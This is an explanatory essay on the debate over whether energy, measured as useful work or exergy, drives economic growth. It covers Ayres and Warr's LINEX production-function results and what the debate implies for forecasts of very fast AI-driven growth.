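# Whether energy supply limits economic growth: the useful-work debate and forecasts of AI-driven growth

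## The question and the terms it uses

Economists disagree about how far economic growth depends on energy. Most treat energy as a minor input, because firms spend only a few percent of their costs on it and can usually use less when its price rises. A smaller group, strongest among ecological economists and physicists, thinks energy has been one of the main causes of growth since the industrial revolution. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr, then at the business school INSEAD in France, quantified this view in *Accounting for Growth* (2002). They argued that raw fuel use explains US growth since 1900 rather badly, but that useful work explains it rather well. Useful work is the motion, heat, light and chemical change obtained from fuel.

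The disagreement has long mattered for climate policy because the answer affects how much it would cost a country to cut its energy use. It now also matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite predictions of AI-driven growth that range from 10–15 percent a year to 30 percent or more, though they doubt them. If energy use must rise in proportion to output, an economy growing at that pace would need its energy supply to grow about as fast, and energy supplies have never grown that fast.

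### Output and its inputs

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. The definition in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (GDP)* subtracts what producers use up in production, so a loaf of bread counts, but the flour and the gas for the baker's oven are not counted a second time. Real GDP is the same total adjusted for price changes. A surgeon's hour and a truckload of gravel both enter the total at their price. The definition does not tie a dollar of output to any particular amount of energy, so any such link has to be established from data.

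A production function is a formula that gives output from amounts of inputs. The most familiar one, the Cobb-Douglas function, has the form

Y = A × Kᵃ × Lᵇ

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour and A is a multiplier that covers everything else. The exponents a and b are output elasticities. An output elasticity is the percentage rise in output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay where they are, so if a is 0.3, one percent more capital brings about 0.3 percent more output.

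Economists can't observe an elasticity directly, so they usually infer it from the input's cost share in the accounts, which is spending on the input as a fraction of the total value of output. An input's output elasticity equals its cost share if markets are competitive, firms maximise profit and can swap inputs as prices change, and doubling every input doubles output. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues discuss this result as the "cost share theorem" in *Exergy economics*. The intuition is that a firm keeps buying electricity as long as another unit brings in more than it costs, so the last unit it buys brings in just what it costs. Energy is less than 5 percent of costs for most producers, so by this reasoning 10 percent more energy should add less than half a percent to output.

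Suppose capital and labour each grow by 1 percent in a year while output grows by 3 percent. With elasticities that sum to one, the two inputs account for 1 percentage point of the growth. The remaining 2 points are the Solow residual, the output growth not accounted for by growth in the measured inputs. Statistical agencies publish it as total factor productivity. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), US private nonfarm output rose by 2.6 percent and the combined input of capital and labour by 1.7 percent, which after rounding leaves a residual of 0.8 percent. The agency weights capital and labour by their shares of total costs, according to the notes to the St. Louis Fed's *Private Business Sector* data series. The calculation does not include energy as a separate input.

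When economists first calculated the residual, it was embarrassingly large. According to Ayres and Warr, studies in the early 1950s found that growth in capital explained only about one eighth of the growth in output per worker. Robert Solow found the same fraction for the United States between 1909 and 1949 in his 1957 paper "Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function". Output per hour of labour had doubled, and seven eighths of the increase came from something other than more capital. Solow called this technical change, but he used the term for "any kind of shift in the production function". Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similar residual, called it "a measure of our ignorance". Both remarks appear in *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, an essay on the history of the subject.

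A gap of that size might simply mean that an input was left out. If the imaginary economy has useful work as a third input, growing by 5 percent a year, the residual depends on the output elasticity assumed for it. If that elasticity is 0.05, in line with energy's cost share, the elasticities of capital and labour sum to 0.95. The three inputs then explain 0.95 + 0.25 = 1.2 points of growth, and the residual falls only from 2 points to 1.8. If the elasticity is 0.5, the inputs explain 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 points and there is no residual. Much of the dispute between Ayres and Warr and their critics is about the size of this elasticity.

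### Energy, exergy and useful work

Energy goes through several stages before it is used. Primary energy is energy as people first take it from nature, such as coal, crude oil, sunlight or wind. Power stations and refineries turn it into delivered energy (energy statisticians call it final energy), such as the electricity and petrol that customers buy. A customer's motor, furnace or bulb then converts delivered energy into useful work. Every stage has losses. Furse (2025), in *Are there biophysical limits to technical change?*, gives the example of a lightbulb powered by coal. Of every 100 units of energy in the coal, about 30 arrive as electricity and about 7 leave the bulb as light.

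The lost 93 units of energy still exist, because energy is conserved. A car turns the chemical energy of its fuel into an equal amount of motion and waste heat, but it uses up the fuel's capacity to do work. This capacity is called exergy, and it is the largest amount of work that a quantity of energy could do as it comes into balance with its surroundings. By the second law of thermodynamics, every real process destroys some exergy. Electricity is nearly all exergy. Furse points out that the ocean holds an enormous amount of heat but hardly any exergy, because it is already close to balance with everything around it.

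The distinction matters most for heating. Furse's example is an oil furnace with an efficiency of 85 percent, so 85 percent of the fuel's energy ends up warming the house. Oil burns at around 2,000°C, hot enough to run a generator before warming the house, but the furnace uses the heat only to make lukewarm air. The fraction of heat that could still become work is 1 − T₀/T, where T is the temperature of the heat and T₀ that of the surroundings, both in kelvin. For a room at 20°C when it is 0°C outside, this is 1 − 273/293, or about 7 percent. The furnace therefore preserves only about 6 percent of the exergy in its fuel.

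Useful work is the exergy that reaches the task after conversion losses, and some authors call it useful exergy. It equals the exergy put in multiplied by the conversion efficiency. *A country-level primary-final-useful (CL-PFU) energy and exergy database* (Brockway, Heun and colleagues, 2024) estimates these efficiencies for the whole world. Multiplying its figures for primary-to-delivered and delivered-to-useful conversion gives an overall efficiency of about 12 percent in 1971 and 16 percent in 2020. Because efficiency rose, useful work grew faster than primary energy over the period, by a factor of 3.2 compared with 2.33.

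Energy intensity is the energy used per unit of real GDP, and headline figures normally count primary energy. Economists call it relative decoupling when output grows faster than energy use, and absolute decoupling when output grows while energy use falls. With better engines and power stations, a country can cut its primary energy per unit of GDP for decades and still need as much useful work per unit of GDP as before. Evidence that output has decoupled from primary energy is therefore only weak evidence that it has decoupled from useful work.

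### What the growth rates add up to

For output to reach M times its present level in n years, it must grow by M^(1/n) − 1 a year. Moll and Imas advise people to choose M first and then calculate the rate, because rates that sound moderate compound into very large numbers.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
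| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Moll and Imas put current growth at about 2 percent a year. Even doubling output in 15 years would require 4.7 percent a year, more than twice that rate. A tenfold rise in 15 years would require 16.6 percent a year. At 30 percent a year, output would double in under three years.

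Energy supply grows much more slowly. World energy demand grew by 1.3 percent in 2025 and electricity demand by about 3 percent, according to *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The Energy Institute (2026), a professional association that counts somewhat differently, puts growth in total energy supply at 1.7 percent. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that electricity demand will grow by 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027. These figures are all far below 16.6 percent, but they reflect what people wanted to buy while the world economy grew by about 3 percent a year, which may be well below what producers could supply if customers wanted far more.

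### Three claims about energy and growth

"Growth depends on energy" can mean at least three things, and readers can easily confuse an argument for one with an argument for another.

1. Fit: useful work, together with capital and labour, reproduces the past course of real GDP.
2. Causation: raising useful work raises real GDP.
3. Proportionality: real GDP cannot rise without a proportional rise in useful work.

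Ayres and Warr's main result was that including useful work in their production function almost eliminated the residual for the United States until about 1980. They cautioned that correlation does not establish cause, and that in most economic models growth drives energy use instead. Such a model would also produce a close fit. Goff, in *Energy and Economic Growth*, also questions whether a past relationship should hold in future at all.

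Showing that useful work causes GDP growth would be a stronger finding, but it would be compatible with almost any forecast. The effect could be small or large, and an output elasticity describes it with the other inputs held fixed, whereas in forecasts of AI-driven growth those inputs change. If the elasticity is as high as 0.5 and useful work grows by 2 percent a year, it contributes 1 percentage point of growth. A forecast of 16.6 percent then needs the other 15.6 points to come from capital, labour and the residual. That is a lot, and a sceptic may well think it too much, but the disagreement is then about how much AI can raise those other terms.

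Proportionality is the claim that output cannot grow faster than useful work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero when inputs must be used in fixed proportions, as with bicycle frames and wheels. Proportionality requires this elasticity to be zero between useful work and all other inputs, and it also rules out any invention that gets more value from the same useful work. Furse comes close to this position when arguing that growth requires greater production and greater production requires more useful exergy. But Furse also splits output per worker into three factors: delivered exergy per worker, the efficiency of converting it into useful work, and output per unit of useful work. Proportionality holds only if the third factor cannot grow, which is an empirical question.

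Stern (2010), in *The Role of Energy in Economic Growth*, argues from thermodynamics that all production involves work and that energy is therefore always essential to it. This does not imply that output is proportional to energy use. A restaurant needs heat to cook, for example, but it can double its takings without doubling its gas bill. In Stern's own model, energy constrains growth strongly when it is scarce and much less when it is abundant. Ayres and Warr do not assert proportionality either. In their data, US output per unit of work fell until around 1970 and rose afterwards, and they wanted to see "new ways of generating value added without doing more work".

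Still, refuting a forecast of multiplied output on energy grounds requires showing both that output is proportional to useful work and that energy supply grows slowly. If both hold, a forecast that output will grow tenfold in 15 years requires useful work to grow tenfold too. If primary energy grows by 1.7 percent a year, it will be 1.29 times its present level by then, so conversion efficiency would have to rise 7.8-fold. Starting from 16 percent, it would have to reach about 125 percent. The forecast would therefore be false, because efficiency cannot exceed 100 percent.

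The contradiction disappears if either premise is false. If people can get more value out of each unit of useful work, an economy ten times larger needs less than ten times as much useful work. If energy supply can grow by 16 percent a year, perhaps because automated factories make solar panels fast enough, there will be enough useful work. Fit and causation alone do not produce the contradiction, even when both are well established. In the many cases between strict proportionality and complete independence, growth needs more useful work but less than proportionally more, and whether energy supply limits growth depends on the actual quantities.

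### The order of the steps

A reader who wants to judge a particular forecast can take the matter in this order:

1. Measure useful work, from fuel statistics and the efficiencies of the devices that use the fuel.
2. Fit past output to capital, labour and useful work, and see what output elasticity comes out.
3. Compare that elasticity with energy's cost share and look for the reason if they differ.
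4. Test whether more useful work leads to more output, or more output to more useful work.
5. Measure how far output has grown, and could grow, without more useful work.
6. Find out what the forecast assumes about energy, openly or otherwise.
7. Calculate how much useful work the forecast economy needs, and from it how much primary energy, with an allowance for better conversion efficiency.
8. Compare the result with what people can build in the next ten years, and then with what an automated industry might be able to build for itself.

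## Measuring useful work

Official statistics cover the fuel a country burns and the electricity it generates, but not the motion and heat that people get out of the fuel. Researchers have to estimate those. Ayres, Ayres and Warr (2002), in *Exergy, Power and Work in the US Economy, 1900-1998*, did so for a century of US data, and the journal *Energy* published their paper in 2003. The calculation has four steps:

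1. Add up the exergy of all fuels, food and animal feed.
2. Divide it among uses: muscle work, electricity, motive power, high- and low-temperature heat, and light.
3. Multiply the exergy going to each use by the conversion efficiency of that use.
4. Add up the results.

The first step is easy for fuels because statistics give their heat content, and their exergy is only a little higher. *Mass, Exergy, Efficiency in the US Economy* (Ayres, 2005) multiplies heat content by 1.04 for natural gas, 1.088 for coal and 1.15 for firewood.

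Dividing the fuel among uses takes more guesswork, because few statistics show what people burned it for. US figures from before 1917 do not separate coal burned in locomotives from coal burned in factory engines, so Ayres and his co-authors split it in proportion to the horsepower of each. For industrial heat, they relied on a survey of American industry in 1972, in which about half the heat had to be above 600°C. They assumed the same share for every year since 1900.

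Conversion efficiency is easy to define for an engine because its output is mechanical work. A furnace produces heat instead, so researchers divide the least exergy that could have done the same job by the exergy the furnace uses. Engineers call this ratio second-law efficiency. For muscle work, Brockway and colleagues estimate the output directly. A manual labourer delivers about 50 watts for some 2,000 hours a year, or about 100 kilowatt-hours. A typical American refrigerator used nearly seven times that much energy in 1993.

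### A boiler and a power station

Suppose a household burns gas containing 100 units of energy (104 units of exergy) in a boiler that is 90 percent efficient. The room receives 90 units of heat. If it is 20°C inside and 0°C outside, as in Furse's furnace example, the share of that heat that could become work (the Carnot factor) is 0.068. The heat therefore contains 90 × 0.068 = 6.1 units of exergy, about 6 percent of the gas's exergy.

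A modern gas power station burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second. Ayres puts the efficiency of such plants at more than 60 percent. At 60 percent, the station turns the same gas into 60 units of electricity, all of it exergy, so it preserves about 58 percent of the gas's exergy. That makes it nearly ten times as efficient as the boiler in exergy terms, even though the boiler is more efficient by the usual energy measure.

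The exergy measure is more informative here. The household could use the 60 units of electricity to run a heat pump, which draws in heat from outdoors. If the pump delivered four units of heat for each unit of electricity it used, the room would receive 240 units of heat. Ignoring power line losses, that is more than two and a half times what the boiler supplied from the same gas.

### The United States from 1900 to 1998

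The table applies the efficiencies that Ayres and colleagues estimated for 1900 and 1990 to an imaginary economy with 100 units of exergy. The split among uses is made up, but it resembles the US pattern in the late twentieth century, when heat and electricity generation each took about a third of the fuel.

| Use | Exergy in | Efficiency, 1900 | Useful work, 1900 | Efficiency, 1990 | Useful work, 1990 |
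|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 35 | 3.8% | 1.3 | 33.3% | 11.7 |
| Vehicles and other engines | 30 | 3% | 0.9 | 13.4% | 4.0 |
| High-temperature industrial heat | 10 | 7% | 0.7 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Industrial steam | 5 | 5% | 0.25 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Space heating | 20 | 0.25% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.6 |
| Total | 100 | 3.2% | 3.2 | 19.8% | 19.8 |

The same fuel yields about six times as much useful work with the machines of 1990 as with those of 1900.

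The electricity figures are the most reliable, because power companies kept records of their fuel. In 1900 they burned about 90,000 British thermal units (Btu) of fuel for each kilowatt-hour they generated, and by the end of the century about 10,000. Since a kilowatt-hour is 3,412 Btu, efficiency rose from under 4 percent to about 34 percent. Nearly all of this gain came before the 1960s. Then the steel in boilers and turbines neared the highest temperatures it could stand, and average efficiency stayed at around 33 percent.

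Over the same century, electricity use grew by a factor of 1,200 according to Ayres and colleagues, and by more than 1,300 according to Ayres and Warr. A chart of electricity output in the Ayres and Warr working paper implies a factor of only about 700. The amounts around 1900 were so small that the growth factor depends heavily on the choice of series and starting year. On any of these figures, use grew far more than the ninefold saving in fuel per kilowatt-hour could offset, so the fuel going into power stations rose roughly a hundredfold.

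Electricity also replaced less efficient machines. A typical factory in 1900 had one steam engine that drove all its machines through leather belts. The engine turned about 6 percent of the coal's energy into motion and the belts lost half of that, so about 3 percent reached the machines. By 1920 a power station and an electric motor together delivered at least 8 percent, and by 1960 about 30 percent.

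The figures for heat are much less reliable. Ayres and his co-authors had almost no data on industrial furnaces in 1900. They knew that steelmaking had become roughly three times as efficient since then and assumed that other industries had improved by the same factor. For space heating, they started from a 1975 study by the American Physical Society, which put the efficiency of an ordinary central furnace at 6 percent, and guessed that furnaces in 1900 were half as efficient. They then lowered both figures because houses leaked heat, arriving at 2 percent for 1970 and 0.25 percent for 1900. Space heating contributes so little useful work that even a large error in its efficiency barely changes the total. If the 1990 figure in the table were 6 percent instead of 3, the total would rise only from 19.8 to 20.4.

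The vehicle figures have a different problem, because Ayres and his co-authors used miles per gallon as a proxy for efficiency. A lighter car therefore counts as more efficient even if its engine is no better. They believed that transport efficiency had probably peaked around 1960, and that cars later went further on a gallon mainly because they had become lighter. Yet their efficiency estimates rise from 9.6 percent in 1960 to 13.4 percent in 1990. In the imaginary economy, that rise adds about 1.1 units of useful work, more than all the space heating.

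### Later databases

*Annual time series data of useful work supply* (Warr, Ayres and colleagues, 2010) extended useful-work estimates beyond the United States to Austria, Japan and the United Kingdom, for 1900 to 2000. The *Primary, Final and Useful Energy Database* from IIASA, a research institute in Austria, covers the whole world from 1900 to 2010, divided into 20 countries and regions. Brockway and colleagues point out that its efficiencies come from economic data rather than from engineering. That is a serious drawback for comparing useful work with GDP, because if the compilers assume that richer countries have better machines, useful work will follow GDP partly because of that assumption.

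The database of Brockway and colleagues uses engineering estimates instead. It covers 152 countries and 85 kinds of device, from car engines to draft animals. Marshall, Brockway and colleagues (2024) released version 1.2, which covers 1960 to 2020. It therefore ends in a pandemic year and predates the recent boom in AI data centres. In July 2026 Brockway and colleagues presented a website for using the data and announced that the figures would soon be available through EXIOBASE, a database of trade between industries and countries.

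Even this database has gaps. It has country-specific data on which devices use which fuel for only 24 countries, and for the others it substitutes data from a similar country. For Belgium, for instance, it uses data from France first, then from Europe as a whole, then a world average. Figures for a single poor country may therefore reflect the devices used elsewhere more than its own.

World totals are more reliable, though the databases agree better on levels than on growth. Brockway and colleagues estimate that the world's exergy efficiency in converting delivered energy to useful work was 15 percent in 1971 and 21 percent in 2010, while the IIASA data give 17 and 22 percent. Efficiency therefore improved by about 40 percent in the first estimate and about 30 percent in the second. This difference matters for a model that explains economic growth by useful work, because the model depends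 on that improvement.

On average from 1971 to 2020, medium- and high-temperature heat made up 36 percent of the world's useful work and transport made up 28 percent. Low-temperature heating and cooling made up only 5.5 percent, although they accounted for 43 percent of useful output when it is measured as energy rather than work.

### Choices that change the answer

The first difficulty is whether to count farm products. Ayres and Warr calculate useful work both with and without crops and working animals, and prefer to include them, partly because the result fits GDP better. Horses and mules turn only about 4 percent of their feed into work, so including them adds a lot to the exergy input and much less to the work output. Including them still affects the measured growth of work more than this suggests, because animals mattered mainly in the early years. According to estimates that Ayres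 and colleagues reproduce, US animals did 16.9 billion horsepower-hours of work in 1900 and machines did 57.6 billion. By 1920 the figures were 15.2 billion and 268.1 billion. Over those twenty years, mechanical work grew 4.7-fold counting machines alone and 3.8-fold counting animals too.

Ayres and Warr leave out human muscle work, which was already a tiny share of the total by 1900. Brockway and colleagues include manual workers, which makes sense for a world database but would count the same people twice in a production function that already has labour as an input.

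Ayres and his co-authors treat electricity as "pure" work and mostly stop counting when it reaches the customer. Brockway and colleagues also subtract the losses in the customer's motor or lamp. If a power station makes 33 units of electricity from 100 units of fuel, the first method counts 33 units of useful work however the customer uses the electricity. The second counts about 1.7 units if it powers old-fashioned light bulbs, at about 5 percent efficiency, and about 10 units if it powers compact fluorescent lamps, at 31 percent.

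Ayres found that the second method shows about the same growth as the first for the United States over the twentieth century. Lamps, motors and refrigerators all improved, but air conditioning and electric heating, which have very low exergy efficiencies, took a growing share of the electricity, so the average efficiency barely changed.

For solar and nuclear power, the problem is what to count as the input. The International Energy Agency assumes that nuclear stations turn 33 percent of their heat into electricity and that solar panels and wind turbines are 100 percent efficient. Under this convention, which Brockway and colleagues adopt, the input for 100 units of electricity counts as about 300 units of primary energy if the source is nuclear and 100 if it is solar. Another convention counts the fuel that a fossil power station would have needed to generate the same electricity, which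 is 250 units if the station is 40 percent efficient. A third counts the sunlight, which is 500 units for a panel that converts a fifth of it.

The choice of convention doesn't change the amount of useful work, but it greatly changes the calculated efficiency. Under the first convention, a country that replaces coal power with solar panels appears to become far more efficient even if all its devices stay the same. Brockway and colleagues note that the choice has made little difference so far because solar and wind have been small, and that it will matter more as they grow. Converting a forecast of useful work back into primary energy requires using the same convention in both directions.

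Estimates of useful work also depend on the temperatures assumed. The boiler's 6 percent assumed that it was 0°C outside. At 10°C the Carnot factor is 1 − 283/293, or 3.4 percent, and the same heat in the same room counts as half as much useful work. Brockway and colleagues use a factor of 5 percent for heating rooms. For industrial heat they use 50 percent at 300°C and 85 percent at 1,600°C, so a wrong guess about how a factory uses its gas can change the result by more than half. These guesses matter more than the ones about homes because industry supplies so much of the total.

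Two reasonable methods of measuring useful work can treat insulation very differently. Ayres and his co-authors count it as part of the efficiency of heating, so a better-insulated house gets more useful work from the same fuel. *Exergy economics*, by Brockway and colleagues, places insulation after the useful stage, as part of the building that holds the heat, so the same house needs less useful work to stay warm. A national insulation programme could therefore raise measured efficiency under the first method and lower measured demand for useful work under the second.

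### How to count computing

This method measures computing poorly. Suppose a data centre uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a day, and its owner installs chips that do ten times as many calculations with the same electricity. If electricity itself counts as useful work, the data centre does 1,000 kilowatt-hours of useful work a day both before and after the change. If a better algorithm gets the same answer with a tenth of the calculations, measured useful work stays the same, or falls if the owner then uses less electricity.

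Measuring the computer's output instead of the electricity it uses does not help. A motor produces motion and a lamp produces light, both of which have a definite exergy, but a computer produces information, and its electricity ends up as heat. Brockway and colleagues gave computers a placeholder efficiency of 0.1 percent, a minimum value they chose so that their matrix calculations would run properly. At that efficiency, the data centre does 1 kilowatt-hour of useful work a day instead of 1,000, and the new chips still don't change the figure. A country that moved electricity from factory motors to data centres would appear to lose nearly all the useful work done with that electricity, however valuable the computing was.

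By this method, useful work therefore rose when power stations began to generate nine times as much electricity from a tonne of coal, but it does not rise when engineers make chips that do more with each kilowatt-hour. Any extra output from those chips appears as growth that useful work does not explain. Ayres and colleagues suspected that this had already happened, and that information technology might account for most of the US growth since 1980 that their method left unexplained.

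They suggested a separate measure for such cases, the amount of service obtained from each unit of work, such as tonne-miles of freight per unit of fuel. For computing, it could be calculations per kilowatt-hour. But services have no common unit, as Brockway and colleagues point out, so nobody can add calculations to tonne-miles to get a national total. For judging a forecast about AI, it is probably most practical to count all of a data centre's electricity as useful work, since someone has to generate it, and to estimate separately how much computing each kilowatt-hour will provide.

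## Fitting economic output to useful work: Ayres and Warr's model

After estimating useful work for every year since 1900, Ayres and Warr added it to a production function alongside capital and labour to see how much growth remained unexplained. They expected a large effect because they saw cheap energy as part of a feedback loop that sustains growth. Discoveries, bigger plants and experience make fuel and power cheaper, so goods cost less to make. Competition leads firms to cut prices, and customers buy more. Wages rise with output, giving firms a reason to replace more labour with powered machines. Production then grows again, adding experience and lowering costs further.

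Ayres and Warr recount in *The Economic Growth Engine* (2009) how mine owners in the eighteenth century began to replace the horses that drove their pumps with steam engines. The engines were crude, but they burned coal from the mine, whereas the horses needed oats. Coal became cheaper, ironmakers began to use it instead of charcoal, and iron became widely available. Electricity followed a similar course after 1900. As power stations improved, prices fell and use grew enormously.

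The size of energy's effect on output has to be estimated from data, because the loop does not determine it. Other researchers had already tried to estimate it using raw energy. The physicist Reiner Kümmel published a model of this kind in 1982, and Cutler Cleveland and colleagues made a similar case for the United States in 1984. According to Ayres and Warr, such models could reproduce two or three decades of growth without a residual but needed recalibrating for longer periods.

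A close fit, even over a few decades, may not show which input matters. Ayres and Warr cite work by Bruce Hannon and John Joyce on US output between 1929 and 1969. With capital and energy as the inputs, the best fit gave energy an elasticity of 0.98 and capital 0.03. With capital and electricity, it gave capital 0.99 and electricity almost nothing. With capital and labour, it gave capital 0.23 and labour 0.85. All three versions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in output, even though capital's elasticity differed widely between them. Ayres and Warr concluded that statistics alone cannot identify the right production function, and this applies to their own function too.

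### The LINEX function

Economists usually choose a production function first and derive the output elasticities from it. Kümmel worked in the opposite direction. He assumed that capital's elasticity falls as machines become more plentiful relative to labour and energy, since even a fully automated factory needs some of both. He also assumed that labour's elasticity falls as machines and energy take over its tasks. Energy's elasticity is whatever remains when the other two are subtracted from one. Integrating these expressions gives the linear-exponential or LINEX function. Ayres and Warr kept its form and replaced energy with useful work, U:

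Y = A × U × exp[a(2 − (L + U)/K) + ab(L/U − 1)]

Here exp[x] means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Output, capital, labour and useful work are index numbers that start at 1 in 1900. The multiplier A should stay constant if the three inputs explain all growth. The parameters a and b are chosen to fit the data. Kümmel described them as "capital efficiency" and "energy demand", but Ayres and Warr concede that neither has a straightforward economic meaning. Couix, who has studied the history and methods of this research, argues more broadly that aggregate production functions offer little insight into the physical side of production.

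If all three inputs double, the ratios inside the brackets stay the same and the U in front doubles, so output doubles. The function therefore has constant returns to scale. To find the elasticities, take logarithms:

ln Y = ln A + ln U + a(2 − (L + U)/K) + ab(L/U − 1)

An input's elasticity is the derivative of ln Y with respect to that input, multiplied by the input. This gives:

- Capital: a(L + U)/K
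- Labour: abL/U − aL/K
- Useful work: 1 − aU/K − abL/U

When the three are added together, the terms in L/K, U/K and L/U all cancel and leave exactly 1. (The 2002 working paper by Ayres and Warr omits energy from the capital elasticity. This must be a slip, because the three elasticities then no longer sum to one.)

The table evaluates these formulas with a = 0.15 and b = 3, which are illustrative values and do not come from Ayres and Warr's fits.

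| Input | Elasticity when K = L = U = 1 | Elasticity when K = U = 3 and L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Labour | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Useful work | 0.4 | 0.7 |

In the last column, machines and useful work have tripled while hours of labour have stayed the same. The LINEX function gives a 2.46-fold rise in output, without any technical progress in the multiplier. A Cobb-Douglas function that kept the starting elasticities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would give a 2.16-fold rise. With elasticities close to the inputs' cost shares (0.28 for capital, 0.68 for labour and 0.04 for energy), it would give only a 1.42-fold rise. The LINEX function can therefore attribute much more growth to the same inputs.

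As the table also illustrates, when a and b are fixed, labour's elasticity falls and useful work's rises whenever machines and useful work grow at the same rate as each other and faster than hours of labour. So if a fitted LINEX function shows useful work becoming more important and labour less important during the twentieth century, part of that result comes from the formula.

Useful work also differs from labour in that the economy has to produce it. Power stations and engines are capital, and people run them, so a production function with capital, labour and useful work as inputs could count some capital and labour twice. Ayres and Warr therefore assume that the energy industries use the three inputs in the same proportions as the rest of the economy, which lets them combine the two into a single function of total inputs. They acknowledge that the energy industries may be somewhat more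 capital-intensive, but treat the difference as a minor correction.

### Capital, labour and raw energy

The standard calculation with capital and labour leaves about half of US growth unexplained. Ayres and Warr report that output grew by about 3.3 percent a year from 1900 to 2004, while a Cobb-Douglas function of capital and labour grew by 1.67 percent. The residual was about 1.6 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of about 5.2 over the period. The residual of 3.9 percent a year given in another chapter of the book cannot be right, because output itself grew more slowly.

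In the 2002 working paper, Ayres and Warr added raw energy to a Cobb-Douglas function with the cost-share weights above, but most of the gap remained. Changing the weights would not have closed it, because US output grew faster than each of the inputs: capital, labour, and energy, whether measured as fuel use or total exergy. With constant returns, the growth rate of output is a weighted average of the growth rates of the inputs, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

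A formula can avoid this only by giving some input a negative weight. When Ayres and Warr estimated the elasticities by regression, requiring only that they sum to one, they got 1.20 for exergy, 0.56 for capital and −0.76 for labour. The negative figure implies that employing fewer workers, with the other inputs unchanged, would raise output. Ayres and Warr rejected the regression as spurious.

### What useful work adds

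Ayres and Warr then fitted the LINEX function four times, each time with a different measure of energy. They used a computer to find the values of a and b that minimized the squared errors while keeping all three elasticities non-negative. The table gives each fit's mean squared error and correlation. The square root of the mean squared error is the typical error, in multiples of US output in 1900. For comparison, output by 1998 was more than 20 times its 1900 level.

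| Third input, besides capital and labour | Mean squared error | Typical error | Correlation (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial energy, mainly fossil fuels | 22.9 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| All exergy, including farm products | 34.5 | 5.9 | 0.98 |
| Useful work without animals | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.99 |
| Useful work with animals | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

Replacing energy with useful work makes the errors much smaller. The correlations barely change, because they measure whether two series move together, not whether they reach the same level. If output grew steadily at 3.3 percent a year and a model predicted a steady 1.7 percent, the logarithms of actual and predicted output would be perfectly correlated, even though the model missed about half the growth.

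When the model includes work done by animals, the residual nearly disappears from 1900 to about 1975, apart from wartime disturbances. After that, the model leaves roughly 12 percent of growth unexplained.

Useful work is exergy multiplied by conversion efficiency, so the fit improves because the model counts efficiency. Ayres and Warr concluded that the technical progress in Solow's residual was almost entirely better conversion of exergy into work. If so, some famous inventions did little to raise output. They argue that medicine lengthened lives without making workers much more productive, and that radio and film took much of their business from newspapers and live theatre. Their conclusion also depends on the high elasticity that the fit gives to useful work.

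The same arithmetic that ruled out raw energy shows why the fit had to get worse in the 1970s. Until around 1970, useful work grew faster than US output, so a weighted average of input growth rates that included it could match output growth. Afterwards, output grew faster than each of capital, labour and useful work, which no constant-returns function with non-negative elasticities and a fixed multiplier can reproduce. The gap may have been small at first, but it would have appeared whatever values Ayres and Warr chose for a and b.

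Ayres and Warr offer two explanations for the gap. One is that the oil price rises of the 1970s made firms save energy, for instance by building lighter and more streamlined cars. The other is that information technology let airlines fill more seats and factories keep their machines busier. Lighter cars explain less of the gap than they seem to, because the useful-work estimates rely on miles per gallon and so already include at least part of the gain. Information technology is a more promising explanation, because useful work does not capture improvements in computing.

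### The estimated elasticities

The 2009 book plots the elasticities year by year. Except during the Second World War, labour's elasticity falls throughout the century in both the United States and Japan, and it is very small by 2004. The elasticity of useful work is up to ten times as high as estimates based on energy's cost share, which suggests a value of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for a cost share of 4 or 5 percent. The 2005 paper by Ayres and Warr found that in the United States, capital's elasticity began to rise slightly during the 1970s, while that of useful work fell slightly.

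Taken literally, these estimates mean that one more unskilled worker, without tools or power, adds almost nothing to output. Ayres and Warr even suggested that falling birth rates in Europe and Japan might be a good thing. But labour still received about 70 percent of all payments, and they called the mismatch between this share and labour's low estimated elasticity "disturbing". They thought the model probably overestimated the elasticity of useful work and underestimated that of labour.

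Ayres and Warr also considered whether the result might be an artefact of the model. In a production function, a firm can make up for less of one input by using more of another, but in the short run a machine is useless without power and most workers need machines. The LINEX function allows inputs to complement each other to some extent, which they counted in its favour. Still, they warned that the procedure used to fit the elasticities was not statistically robust.

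### Japan and information technology

The book extends the US series to 2005 and adds Japan, which used only about half as much exergy per unit of output as the United States throughout the century. Ayres and Warr left out most of the 1940s, fitted the years before and after separately, and let a and b change within each period. This makes a close fit easier, because parameters that change over time can absorb growth that the inputs do not explain, much as Solow's residual does. Kümmel and colleagues had also matched output in the United States, West Germany and Japan almost perfectly with five parameters by letting parameters change over time. Ayres and Warr also tried constant values of a and b within each period and report that the fit was only slightly worse.

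For comparison, Ayres and Warr fitted a Cobb-Douglas function with useful work as the third input. For the United States before the war, the elasticities were 0.33 for capital, 0.31 for labour and 0.35 for useful work. After the war they were 0.78, −0.03 and 0.25. They changed so much that it is hard to treat any of them as a stable property of the economy. For postwar Japan, the book gives the elasticity of useful work as 0.15 in a table but 0.34 in the labels on a chart.

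The LINEX function fit the data better than the Cobb-Douglas function for most of the period, but it underestimated US growth from about 1992. Its postwar errors also tended to persist from year to year, which often means an input is missing. Ayres and Warr suspected that computers were part of the reason and that trade might be another. When Americans import steel or machinery, the useful work that went into making it happens abroad and is not counted in US figures. Japan exported many such goods, and the function's errors for Japan in recent years had the opposite sign, as the trade explanation predicts. Ayres and Warr presented this as a conjecture that still needed testing.

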